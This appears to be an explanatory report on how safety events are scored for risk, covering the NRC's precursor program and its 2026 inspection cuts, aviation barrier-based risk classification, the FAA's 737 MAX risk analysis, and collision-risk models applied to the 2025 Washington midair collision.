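Scoring events also helps the NRC improve its risk models of individual plants. When analysts fit a real event to a model, they may find that it omits a shared cause of failure, a support system, or another way for the crew to cool the core. The agency sends the finished analyses to plant operators, who can use them to check their own models and learn from the events.

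Precursor analysis can also serve as a check on inspections. After a serious event, the NRC estimates the risk within several days to decide how large an inspection to carry out. Inspectors then rate each of the operator's mistakes separately. Precursor analysts have more time, assess all the simultaneous failures together, and include those that were nobody's fault. They can therefore find that problems inspectors rated as minor individually were serious in combination.

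The program gave up some of this independence in 2006, when it began to adopt inspectors' ratings for simpler cases. The change saved the work of about three full-time staff, but analysts do not check the ratings they adopt. By 2024 inspection ratings accounted for 51 percent of the previous ten years' precursors, down from 69 percent in 2016, so the program was analyzing a growing share itself.

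### The 2017 review

In 2015 Lochbaum called the program "about as useful as an appendix on a mannequin". He argued that the analyses took so long to appear that everyone had already identified the necessary repairs. He knew of no case in which the program had revealed a previously unknown problem, or in which its results had sped up or delayed a repair.

Two years later, when the NRC was looking for work it could drop, an internal review team reached a similar conclusion. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program and Operating Experience (OpE) Program*, the team recommended in March 2017 that the agency eliminate the program and meet its aims in other ways. The committee that had commissioned the review was divided, so its chairman asked the deputy directors of the two offices involved to consider the matter further.

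The deputy directors decided to keep the program. They thought it useful for judging complicated events, tracking the industry's overall health, measuring the effectiveness of the NRC's own regulation and informing the public. But they conceded that other parts of the agency had not historically used its results to make decisions, change their programs or send further warnings to the industry. That concession supports Lochbaum's main complaint, since even a program that measures risk well does not reduce it if nobody acts on the results.

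The deputy directors asked for faster analyses, lower costs and more use of the results elsewhere in the agency. One target was the initial screening, which in 2016 had passed 63 reports to analysts, who dismissed 52 without a detailed analysis. The two managers who followed up, Nakoski and Elliott, proposed tighter criteria and a smaller, more experienced group of analysts. They also wanted an analyst at the meetings where other staff discuss recent events, so that staff would have information about risk before making decisions. *Review of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Nakoski and Elliott, 2018) reports that the deputy directors approved these recommendations.

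### The 2026 inspection decision

Precursor counts later contributed to a major decision to inspect plants less. In 2024 Congress required the NRC to identify improvements to its inspections, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on plants. The staff responded with *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, in which King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, proposed a 38 percent cut to the routine inspection that every plant receives.

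| Area | Hours per site each year, existing program | Proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Corrective action, event follow-up and performance indicators | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The total includes a reduction that the staff had already made in 2025 by telling inspectors to check the minimum number of items in each procedure instead of the usual number. It also includes security changes from a separate proposal. At least two resident inspectors would remain at every plant.

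The staff's main argument was that plants had improved much faster than required inspection hours had fallen. According to King, the yearly number of precursors had fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years. Reactor shutdowns since 2020 had averaged about half as many per year as in 2000 to 2004, despite a slight recent rise. Inspection findings rated White or worse had been about 70 percent less frequent since 2015 than in the previous 15 years, and poor ratings on the NRC's performance indicators had fallen by 86 percent. Over the same 25 years, required inspection hours had fallen by only about 7 percent. King acknowledged that these trends could not show exactly how many hours were needed.

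The staff also looked at what each type of inspection had found. Inspectors had made 972 findings in ten years under the procedure for checking corrective action programs, more than under any other. Only 12 were rated White, and none came from the large team inspection that visited each plant every two years. The staff proposed to abolish that inspection and give its work to the resident inspectors.

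On March 25, 2026, the Commission approved the proposals with changes (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). It kept the corrective action team inspection but made it smaller and narrower and reduced it to once every three years. It also cut engineering inspections, which look for hidden design faults, more than the staff had proposed. The staff had wanted to replace an average of 280 hours a year with a 175-hour inspection every year. The Commission decided to hold that inspection every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly 80 percent from the original 280.

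The change to engineering inspections would by itself bring the total reduction to about 44 percent, before adding back the time for the corrective action inspection that the Commission kept. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, a fact sheet on the vote, still gives 38 percent.

The Commission also raised the threshold for recording minor findings. Inspectors will now generally document a finding only if it had an actual effect, such as a shutdown or an inoperable safety system. Operators must still correct problems below the threshold.

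*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* lists the falling number of precursors among his reasons for voting in favor. It attributes part of the improvement to the portable backup equipment that plants installed after the 2011 Fukushima accident. This supports the staff's case, because such equipment makes a plant safer regardless of how often inspectors visit.

### Objections to the staff's case

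King listed several drawbacks of the plan. Without large team inspections, inspectors might miss some hidden faults, and the NRC might be slower to notice early signs of declining performance. Resident inspectors would have more discretion, which could make inspections less consistent. Outsiders might lose confidence if the agency published fewer findings. The new threshold for findings drew a formal objection within the NRC, and the sign-off page shows that the signatory for one of its four regional offices did not concur. The agency has not published the objection.

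The staff also concluded more than the statistics support. The statistics all come from years in which plants received about 2,000 hours of routine inspection. They show that plants improved under that regime, but not whether the improvement would last with 1,245 hours. Some of it would, because new equipment stays in place. Inspections may matter more for maintenance and procedures, which can deteriorate without any change to the plant's design.

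King's measures also overlap. About half of the precursors from 2015 to 2024 were inspection findings rated White or worse, so a fall in such findings automatically lowers the number of precursors. Many other precursors began with a reactor shutdown, so the four declines are not independent evidence. King also attributed much of the fall in findings to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous. This reduces risk, but it does not mean that operators are making fewer mistakes.

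A count of precursors also gives the two power losses that dominated the decade's risk the same weight as a fault that barely reached 10⁻⁶. But looser standards probably don't explain the 60 percent decline. The NRC last amended its reporting rule in 2001, near the start of the period, and analysts have since added earthquakes and high winds to their calculations, which tends to raise scores.

Some of the cuts affect areas where the program had found serious problems. The staff proposed fewer hours for checking boric acid corrosion, which damaged the vessel's lid at Davis-Besse. Corrective action programs, which will get fewer team inspections, were one of the two most common causes of failure in Hunter's review. Weaver himself wrote that engineering inspections find hidden weaknesses before they become significant risks. The NRC kept some inspection in each area, so this evidence doesn't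 prove that the cuts are unsafe.

### How fewer inspections could lower the count

Because inspectors help to find precursors, fewer inspections might lower the number recorded without making plants any safer. This is an inference from how the program works. About 38 of the decade's 74 precursors came from inspection ratings. If a 38 percent cut in inspection hours reduced those findings by the same proportion, the program would have recorded about 60 precursors instead of 74, a fall of nearly 20 percent with no change at the plants.

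The true effect is likely to be smaller. Operators must report most serious failures whether or not an inspector notices them, and precursor analysts can score an event that has no inspection rating, as they did for the Sequoyah generator. In 2024 only one of the ten precursors, the generator failure at Waterford, had no operator's report. If that share is typical, the same reduction would lower the count by only about 4 percent. The effect could be larger, because inspectors sometimes prompt an operator to report a problem or discover that a fault lasted longer than the operator thought.

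Any such loss would matter because the Commission intends to watch for a decline in safety. It told the staff to review the new program, with one assessment due in December 2028, and allowed for more inspections if performance declines significantly. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* that the staff can make most future changes without a Commission vote. Aird's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* reports that the staff had earlier asked to suspend some of its self-assessments for 2024 and 2025, including the annual report to the Commission.

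Precursor counts would give a slow warning even if inspectors missed nothing. At the recent rate, the program should find about 15 precursors in two years. If the true rate rose by half, the count would be about 22, but an unchanged rate would also produce 22 or more about 5 percent of the time. So a reviewer with two years of data would have only about an even chance of detecting a 50 percent increase. Annual results also arrive late. The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on June 16, nearly three months after the Commission had voted.

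## Scoring an aviation occurrence by the barriers that were left

An NRC analyst can score an event with a risk model of the plant where it happened. An airline's safety staff rarely have a comparable model of their own operations, so they replace most of the calculation by asking what accident the event could credibly have become and what was left to prevent it. European aviation authorities ask much the same questions under a scheme that EU law requires.

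### The ARMS matrix

The Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) working group, made up of aviation safety professionals, designed a method for airlines called Event Risk Classification. *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes and assesses the method. The grader first names the most credible accident, which is often milder than the worst one imaginable. For example, a hard landing could destroy an aircraft, but the most credible result is usually damage to the landing gear. The grader then judges how effective the remaining barriers were and reads the score from a matrix.

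| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the aircraft or several deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| One or two deaths, serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The United crew that descended too early towards Dulles in 1974 could have hit the mountain. A grader would give the event 2,500 if they thought only luck had saved the crew, or 500 if they thought the crew might still have noticed the error.

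Airlines can add up these values to follow their risk over time. But a potential catastrophe with no barrier left counts only 50 times as much as one with effective barriers. In the imaginary nuclear plant, the failure of just one of two generators raised an event's score by the same factor. An airline's total can therefore rise because its staff report more well-controlled events, even while the dangerous ones become rarer.

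ICAO considers the method simple and less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix. The event has already happened, so nobody has to guess how likely it was. Graders still have to judge the remaining barriers, and ICAO gives no measure of how often they agree. ICAO also notes that the method treats an accident as a linear sequence, which fits poorly with accidents that arise from interactions between parts of a system. The working group no longer meets, and nobody has reviewed the method since 2010. Airlines may change the values in the matrix, so one airline's total may not be comparable with another's.

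The matrix grades only the event that happened. For a hazard that could recur, the ARMS group developed a separate method that multiplies four factors, covering prevention, avoidance, recovery and loss limitation. This method is closer to an event tree, but the user has to estimate how often the hazard arises.

### The European scheme

The European Commission (2020) adopted the European Risk Classification Scheme in Regulation 2020/2034, which has applied since January 1, 2021. EFTA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) lists it as in force throughout the European Economic Area, which includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as well as the EU. Under the EU's reporting law, an airline sends its own risk classification with a report, and the authority reviews it under the European scheme. Airlines can therefore keep methods such as the ARMS matrix, so the same event may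 have one score at the airline and another at the authority. The *Guide Classification des risques*, which France's environment ministry wrote as part of introducing the scheme, describes the methods that French organizations most commonly use.

*The common European risk classification scheme*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), divides the grader's judgment into smaller steps. The grader first picks the most likely of ten accident types, such as an airborne collision or a collision with terrain. The number of people who could have died then determines a severity letter: X for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one and E for none.

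For the second half of the score, the grader works through eight barriers in a fixed order, each weighted by its strength.

| | Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2 | Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3 | Regulations and procedures | 3 |
| 4 | People noticing the danger and acting | 2 |
| 5 | Warning systems, and people obeying them | 3 |
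| 6 | Late recovery | 1 |
| 7 | Protections, including luck | 1 |
| 8 | Low energy (only for ground damage, excursions and injuries) | 1 |

### Scoring a runway incursion

Suppose an airliner with 150 passengers is accelerating for takeoff when a smaller aircraft taxis onto the runway ahead by mistake. The controller sees it and tells the airliner's crew to stop, which they do with room to spare. The airport has an alarm for runway conflicts, but it has not yet gone off. A grader would score the event as follows:

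1. Choose the likeliest accident, which is a collision on the runway.
2. Estimate the possible deaths. There could have been more than 100, so the letter is X.
3. Find the barrier that stopped the event. This was the controller's vigilance, barrier 4, with a weight of 2. The first three barriers come before it and earn nothing.
4. Judge which later barriers were left. The alarm would probably have sounded (3), the crew might have braked or swerved at the last moment (1), and the aircraft might have missed each other by luck (1). The low-energy barrier does not apply.
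5. Add the weights, which gives 7.
6. Convert the sum to a barrier score from 0 to 9. Each pair of weights shares a score, and 7 or 8 gives a 4.

The event is an X4. The scheme assigns it a value of 100, so that analysts can add the values of different events together. Each step down in barrier score multiplies the value by ten, up to 1,000,000 for an X0, which is an accident. The table shows how the same incursion would score if it had ended differently.

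| How the incursion ended | Weights counted | Score | Numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller stopped it, with the alarm in reserve | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4 | 100 |
| The controller missed it, but the alarm stopped it | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | X3 | 1,000 |
| The controller stopped it at an airport with no alarm | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | X2 | 10,000 |
| The crew braked at the last moment | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1 | 100,000 |
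| The aircraft missed each other by luck | 1 | X1 | 100,000 |

The alarm changes the value of an incursion that the controller stopped by a factor of 100, even though the alarm never sounded. Graders may have to assume that such a barrier would have worked, and the scheme gives an assumed barrier the same weight as a known one. Small differences of opinion between graders can also change an event's value. If a second grader thought that the airliner was already too fast for a late recovery, the first row's sum would fall from 7 to 6, and the event would become an X3 with ten times the value. A one-point drop from 8 would not have changed the event's class or value.

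The size of the aircraft also affects the result. The incursion would be an S4, worth 50, with 80 people at risk instead of more than 100, and an M4, worth 10, with 12. The scheme colors events worth 5,000 or more red, those from 50 to 1,000 yellow and those worth 10 or less green. The same mistake by the same controller would therefore be yellow with 80 or more than 100 people at risk, but green with 12.

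### A ranking or a probability

The barrier score is a number from 0 to 9, not a probability, although EASA calls it the "probability of the potential accident outcome". To convert it to one, we could assume that an X0, worth 1,000,000, is a certain accident. An X4, worth 100, would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an accident. Every two points of weight reduce the value tenfold, so a barrier with one point would fail about 1 time in 3, and a warning system, with three points, about 1 time in 32.

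The scheme includes no failure data to support such figures. Adding weights also does not account for common-cause failure. Fog, for example, may prevent a controller from seeing the smaller aircraft and the airliner's crew from seeing it in time. A grader who knows this can mark both barriers as failed but cannot mark either as weakened.

The score therefore ranks events. It would give a probability only if someone compared scores with outcomes over many years and found, for instance, about one accident for every 10,000 events graded X4.

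Ranking the reports is enough to decide which to investigate first, but adding their values also assumes that the ratios between the values are right. The European scale gives an X1 near miss 100,000, the same as a crash that killed 2 to 19 people and more than 999 X4 events combined. In the ARMS matrix, a potential catastrophe that no remaining barrier would have stopped counts only 50 times as much as one with effective barriers left. If an airline had fewer serious near misses but many more minor ones than the year before, its total could therefore fall on the European scale and rise on the ARMS scale.

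### Models that estimate accident probabilities

To get an actual probability, analysts need a model closer to the NRC's plant models. The Dutch government commissioned one, the Causal Model for Air Transport Safety (CATS), after a Boeing 747 freighter crashed into an Amsterdam apartment complex in 1992. The government's existing statistical model estimated the risk to people living near airports but ignored the causes of crashes, so it could not show which safety measures would help. A consortium that included Roger Cooke built CATS between 2005 and 2008. Cooke had co-written the 1990 paper criticizing how the American nuclear program added its scores.

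The Netherlands Ministry of Transport's *Causal Model for Air Transport Safety* (2009) describes a model built from event sequence diagrams, which are much like event trees. The builders drew a separate diagram for each type of accident in each phase of flight and used fault trees to represent the causes of each failure. They then converted the diagrams and fault trees into a single Bayesian belief net, a network of variables in which the probabilities for one variable depend on the values of others. The final model has 33 accident scenarios.

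This structure avoids two limits of ordinary event trees. A variable such as crew workload can have many values instead of just "failed" or "worked". One variable can also influence several parts of the model. For example, low fuel may stop the engines, and it also gives the crew less chance to abandon a bad landing and try again. In separate trees, these effects would be modeled as unrelated.

CATS needed several thousand numbers. Its builders took some from ICAO's accident database, from airlines and airports, and from audits in which observers watch crews on ordinary flights. Experts estimated others. A separate database records the source and quality of each number. The hardest to find were about exposure, such as how often an instrument failed without a crash and on how many flights it worked.

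The results are correspondingly uncertain. The ministry's report warns that errors of a factor of 1.5 build up quickly through the model's layers, and six in the same direction would make the result wrong by more than a factor of ten. The report argues that the experts who otherwise decide such questions are just as uncertain. That is fair, but a calculated probability can look more reliable than an expert's opinion. The builders could check whether CATS reproduced the effects of past design changes, but they could not validate it independently because they had used nearly all the available data to build it.

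The FAA's Integrated Safety Assessment Model also uses event sequence diagrams. Of its 35 diagrams, 30 came from the Dutch scenarios, and an FAA working group added the other five. The two models may therefore omit the same things, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent models.

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, built its Integrated Risk Picture to estimate how much air traffic management contributes to accidents. The model uses fault trees for different types of accident and combines accident and incident records with expert judgment.

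A later model makes more use of recorded traffic. *Safety performance functions to predict separation minima infringements in en-route airspace* (Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Gómez Comendador and colleagues, 2022) adapts a Eurocontrol barrier model for pairs of aircraft that come within 20 nautical miles of each other. The model estimates whether the pair would lose separation if nobody intervened, and whether the controller notices the conflict and resolves it. If the controller does not resolve it, the model estimates whether an automatic alert sounds and whether someone acts in time.

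Experts helped decide which variables affect each barrier, and the probabilities came from how often each outcome appeared in the data. Frequencies can be used this way because pairs of aircraft come close to each other very often. However, the model stops at a loss of separation, so it omits the step from there to a collision, which is the last and rarest.

### The fault in the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has another method for deciding what to do about a known defect in an airliner, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Its best-known use followed the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018.

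The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On Flight 610 the sensor was faulty, and MCAS pushed the nose down when it was not too high. The last barrier was the crew, who had to recognize the problem and switch off the motor that was moving the tail. The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the evening before, and that crew landed safely. The European scheme would give that earlier flight an X for severity, and a score of X1, in the red area, if the grader considered the recovery late. But the FAA's calculation began with the accident rather than with this near miss.

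The agency first issued an emergency directive on November 7 reminding pilots how to deal with the fault, FlightGlobal reported. It completed its risk analysis in December.

### How the FAA reached 15 accidents

TARAM has one calculation for faults that occur at a constant rate and another for parts that wear out, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The FAA treated the MAX fault as the first kind. In outline, the calculation is:

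Expected accidents = flights by the whole fleet × faults per flight × conditional accident probability

Expected deaths = expected accidents × people on board × injury ratio

The injury ratio allows for survivors and for people on the ground. The FAA set it at 1.05, assuming that everyone on board would die, along with five people on the ground for every 100 occupants.

The conditional accident probability was 1 in 100. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had concluded that 99 of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the Max's certification, thought this far too optimistic. One of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

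With these inputs, the FAA projected 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed MCAS. The committee puts the fleet's life at 30 years and the projected death toll at more than 2,900. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the fleet's life at about 45 years. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents.

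If 1 crew in 100 failed to recover from a false activation of MCAS, 15.4 accidents would result from about 1,540 activations. If 1 crew in 10 failed, the same number of activations would cause 154 accidents.

### The decision to keep flying

FAA staff presented the analysis to a review board in Seattle on December 11, 2018. The agency expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019, and it let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

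The lifetime total makes this look more reckless than it was by the FAA's own figures. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 accidents is about 1 per 9,400 aircraft-years. If about 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until the fix, the chance of an accident was about 1 in 40, which is still high for a known defect in a passenger aircraft. If 1 crew in 10 failed, the expected number of accidents before July would have been about 0.25, which means a chance of more than 1 in 5 of at least one accident.

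At a hearing in December 2019, FAA administrator Stephen Dickson defended the decision. According to Aerospace America, the agency had believed the directive was sufficient. Dickson also testified that the FAA had not known the root cause of the crash. He later wrote to the committee that the agency had known about the faulty sensor and the part MCAS played, and had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. He defended relying on crews in the interim, saying "Pilots are part of the system".

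### What the second crash showed

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, less than five months after Flight 610, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. An average of about 310 aircraft flew for a little over four months, or about 112 aircraft-years. On the FAA's figures, the chance of an accident in that time was about 1 in 80.

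Such a coincidence is possible, but an error in the inputs is more likely. The FAA's figures imply about 1.2 false activations in those 112 aircraft-years, and at least one occurred, so the assumed fault rate was consistent with events. The assumption about crews was not, because Flight 302 was the first known activation after the directive and its crew failed to recover. That outcome was 50 times as likely if half of all crews would fail as if 1 in 100 would. One flight cannot establish the true rate, and other crews may have recovered without anyone recording an MCAS fault, but the main error was probably in the assumption about how crews would respond.

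Critics had found the same weakness in the early nuclear estimates, but it mattered more in the MAX calculation because the crew was the only barrier left. An error in the probability assigned to the crew's response directly affected the result, and the FAA had no data on how crews responded to this fault under the new directive.

Boeing's certification work would not have supplied the missing evidence. In a presentation to the FAA on December 17, 2018, the company acknowledged that it had finished analyzing combined failures before it changed the design of MCAS and had not repeated the analysis. It had also judged repeated false activations to be no worse than a single one. Boeing still concluded that it had broken no rules, and the FAA's review in early 2019 also found no violations.

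The National Academies later found that neither the TARAM handbook nor the FAA's order on using it explained how decision-makers should take uncertainty into account. For the MAX, an analyst could have shown the result at several rates of crew failure, as NRC analysts do when they test an assumption about operators. The Academies also found that TARAM did not refer to the fault trees that manufacturers prepare for certification. Linking the two would help only if manufacturers kept their fault trees up to date.

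The FAA published a draft revision of the handbook for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). Under an accompanying FAA draft policy statement, the calculated risk would be one of several factors in deciding whether an aircraft is safe. Most manufacturers of large airliners also use all or part of TARAM, so changes to the handbook could affect their analyses as well as the FAA's.

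## Estimating collision risk from how close aircraft came

Barrier scoring depends on a grader's judgment of what was left to prevent an accident. Analysts can instead use the measured distance between two aircraft to calculate how likely a collision was. These calculations cover the step from a loss of separation to a collision, which the barrier model for pairs of aircraft left out.

### The Reich model for ocean routes

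Many aircraft follow parallel tracks over the oceans, where they are beyond the range of ground radar. To decide how far apart the tracks should be, ICAO uses models that Reich published in 1966, according to *Collision risk quantification for pairs of recorded aircraft trajectories* (Kallinen, Barry and McFadyen, 2023).

A Reich model treats each aircraft as a box with the aircraft's length, width and height. Two aircraft collide if their boxes overlap in all three dimensions at once. Flights on neighboring tracks often draw level with each other, which produces an overlap along the track. A collision also requires a sideways overlap, usually because one aircraft has strayed, and an overlap in height. In simplified form:

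Fatal accidents per flight hour = 2 × N × S × H × k

N is the number of times per flight hour that two aircraft on neighboring tracks pass each other. S is the probability that they overlap sideways, and H is the probability that they overlap in height. The factor of 2 is included because one collision counts as two fatal accidents. The factor k allows for aircraft that drift into each other partway through a pass. k is close to 1 when the aircraft meet head-on, because the pass lasts a fraction of a second, but it can exceed 2 when one slowly overtakes the other.

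Suppose two tracks are 50 nautical miles apart and carry traffic in opposite directions at the same height.

| Quantity | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | One pass for every 10 flight hours | 0.1 |
| Chance that one of the two has strayed | 1 in 10,000 for each aircraft | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chance that the stray is in line with the other | It could be anywhere within 100 miles of its own track, and the wings overlap within 0.03 miles on either side | 0.06 / 200 = 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
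| S | The two chances above, multiplied | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| H | Both aircraft hold the same height fairly accurately | 0.5 |
| k | Head-on traffic | 1 |

The result is 2 × 0.1 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.5, or 6 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. *Data-Driven Airborne Collision Risk Modelling using a Probability Density Function* (Figuet, Monstein and Barry, 2023) gives the usual target for flights en route as 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, divided equally among the three dimensions. The sideways share is 5 × 10⁻⁹, so these tracks are slightly too close together.

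This estimate doesn't require observing a collision, but S depends on rare, large errors that are almost as hard to observe. The example assumes that a stray aircraft could be anywhere in a wide band. If 1 in 10 stray aircraft instead had a wrong position in the navigation computer and followed the neighboring track, staying within 0.1 miles of its center, S and the accident rate would both be about 100 times larger. Accurate navigation makes this mistake more dangerous because both aircraft follow the same line closely.

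Figuet and colleagues describe a related model for an aircraft that crosses a stream of traffic by mistake:

P = (2λ / δ) × √(1 + ((V₂ cos θ − V₁) / (V₂ sin θ))²)

Here λ is the diameter of an aircraft, δ is the spacing between aircraft in the stream, V₁ is the speed of the stream, V₂ is the speed of the intruder and θ is the crossing angle. If the aircraft are 0.03 miles across and 10 miles apart, and the intruder crosses at a right angle and at the stream's speed, P is about 0.0085. An intruder at the same height as the stream then has about a 1 in 120 chance of a collision if nobody reacts. P is a conditional accident probability, like the score of a nuclear event.

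These formulas assume straight, orderly routes. Near airports, where aircraft turn and climb, Figuet and colleagues replace the stream with a density map built from recorded flights and add up the risk along the intruder's path. They used the method to study departures from one Zurich runway and abandoned landings on another. The airport does not let the two runways operate independently, so the researchers used the recordings to help estimate the risk of a procedure nobody had tried.

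### Extrapolating from near misses

An analyst can estimate collision risk by counting how often aircraft come within various distances of each other, such as 1,000 and 500 feet, then fitting a curve to the counts and extending it to the distance at which aircraft touch. Peter Brooker did this in the *Journal of Navigation*, using the closest distances in British Airprox reports, which pilots and controllers file when they think aircraft came dangerously close. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve, as data from Washington's Reagan National Airport show.

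In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives counts of earlier encounters. One set of radar data, covering airplanes using the airport and helicopters on two nearby routes, contained 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet. The monthly averages imply that the data spanned 62 months.

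Halving the distance cut the number of encounters by a factor of 11.7. If the misses had been spread at random, it would have cut the number by a factor of four, because the area would be a quarter as large. The drop was presumably larger because routes, controllers and pilots were keeping aircraft apart. The next table extends the count of 348 down to 50 feet, roughly the distance at which a jet and a helicopter would touch.

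| Each time the distance halves, the count falls by a factor of | Expected collisions in 62 months | One collision about every |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (pure chance) | 3.5 | 18 months |
| 11.7 (as between 1,000 and 500 feet) | 0.10 | 50 years |
| 32 (avoidance works better at close range) | 0.0035 | 1,500 years |

All three curves fit the count at 500 feet, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. An analyst working before the accident could have doubted the first curve, since it gave only a 3 percent chance of going 62 months without a collision. The analyst could not have used the accident record or the two counts to choose between the other two curves.

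Extreme value theory makes the choice of curve less arbitrary. Under fairly broad conditions, the most extreme observations in a large sample follow a known family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. For encounters already within a distance u, the share that come within a smaller distance d is:

(1 + ξ(u − d) / σ)^(−1/ξ)

The analyst estimates the scale σ and the shape ξ from the few closest encounters. If ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at some distance. If aircraft at that distance would not yet touch, the model gives a collision a probability of zero. The method also assumes that whatever produced the recorded misses works the same way down to the point of contact. Pilots who swerve at the last moment would break that assumption.

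### Scoring recorded pairs of flights

Air traffic services usually count losses of separation or have staff grade them, which is slow and subjective. Kallinen and colleagues instead calculate a collision risk for each recorded pair of flights, using a formula that can process thousands of encounters.

At each moment of an encounter, the method projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and calculates the probability that they would collide, allowing for uncertainty about their positions. It multiplies this by the probability that nobody would have intervened in time. Two pairs of aircraft that pass at the same distance can therefore get different scores. Two aircraft flying steadily side by side may have had little chance of colliding, while two others may have been heading straight for each other until a late turn.

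The researchers estimated how long an intervention takes by combining earlier studies of radio conversations. A controller takes about 15 to 30 seconds to notice a problem and start talking, and about 5 seconds to give the message. The pilot then has to answer and begin a maneuver, and the aircraft needs another 15 to 75 seconds to move clear. The researchers assumed that no intervention works in less than 45 seconds, and that the chance of the problem remaining unresolved then falls exponentially with a time constant of 45 seconds.

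| Time left before the closest approach | Chance that intervention comes too late |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100% |
| 60 seconds | 72% |
| 90 seconds | 37% |
| 3 minutes | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 0.3% |

This gives a barrier a probability, whereas the European scheme gives it only a weight. But the studies behind it vary widely, and Kallinen and colleagues say users should adjust the figures to their own airspace. An overworked controller may take much longer to intervene. Over the oceans, where messages go by satellite, interventions take 4 to 14 minutes.

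### The Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342, with 64 people on board, collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter carrying a crew of three while approaching Reagan National. About five minutes earlier, a controller had asked the airliner's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which meant circling over the east side of the Potomac River. The helicopter was flying south along the river on Helicopter Route 4, where the maximum altitude was 200 feet.

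The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but they did not receive the word "circling". The crew said they could see the jet and asked for visual separation, meaning they would keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. About 20 seconds before impact, he asked again whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch as he spoke, blocking part of the instruction. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people. An instrument error had probably made the helicopter's pilots think they were 100 feet lower than they were, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).

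A helicopter flying the route at 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the correct approach to runway 33, and the gap shrank farther out over the river. The FAA told investigators that it had not designed the helicopter routes to separate helicopters from airplanes, but three pilots from the helicopter's battalion had assumed that the altitude limits provided that separation.

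### What the encounters could have shown beforehand

The FAA's information-sharing program, ASIAS, counted encounters between commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. Commercial aircraft made 944,179 takeoffs and landings there in those 39 months.

| Sideways distance | Vertical distance | Encounters | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 1 in 62 operations |
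| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 1 in 11,100 |

The last rate is 0.009 percent of operations, though the NTSB's report gives 0.004 percent. The 85 encounters are separate from the 85 voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters that airline pilots filed between February 2020 and October 2024.

Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine. Pilots at this airport commonly agreed to keep clear of each other by eye, and the radar counts do not show when they had done so. The 85 closest encounters are a better basis for an estimate.

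For a rough calculation, suppose these 85 misses were spread evenly over the space up to 1,500 feet to either side and 200 feet above or below. A regional jet and a Black Hawk would touch if their centers passed within about 65 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically. The chance of a collision in each encounter is then 65/1,500 × 20/200, or about 1 in 230. Multiplying by 85 gives 0.37 expected collisions in 39 months, or one about every nine years.

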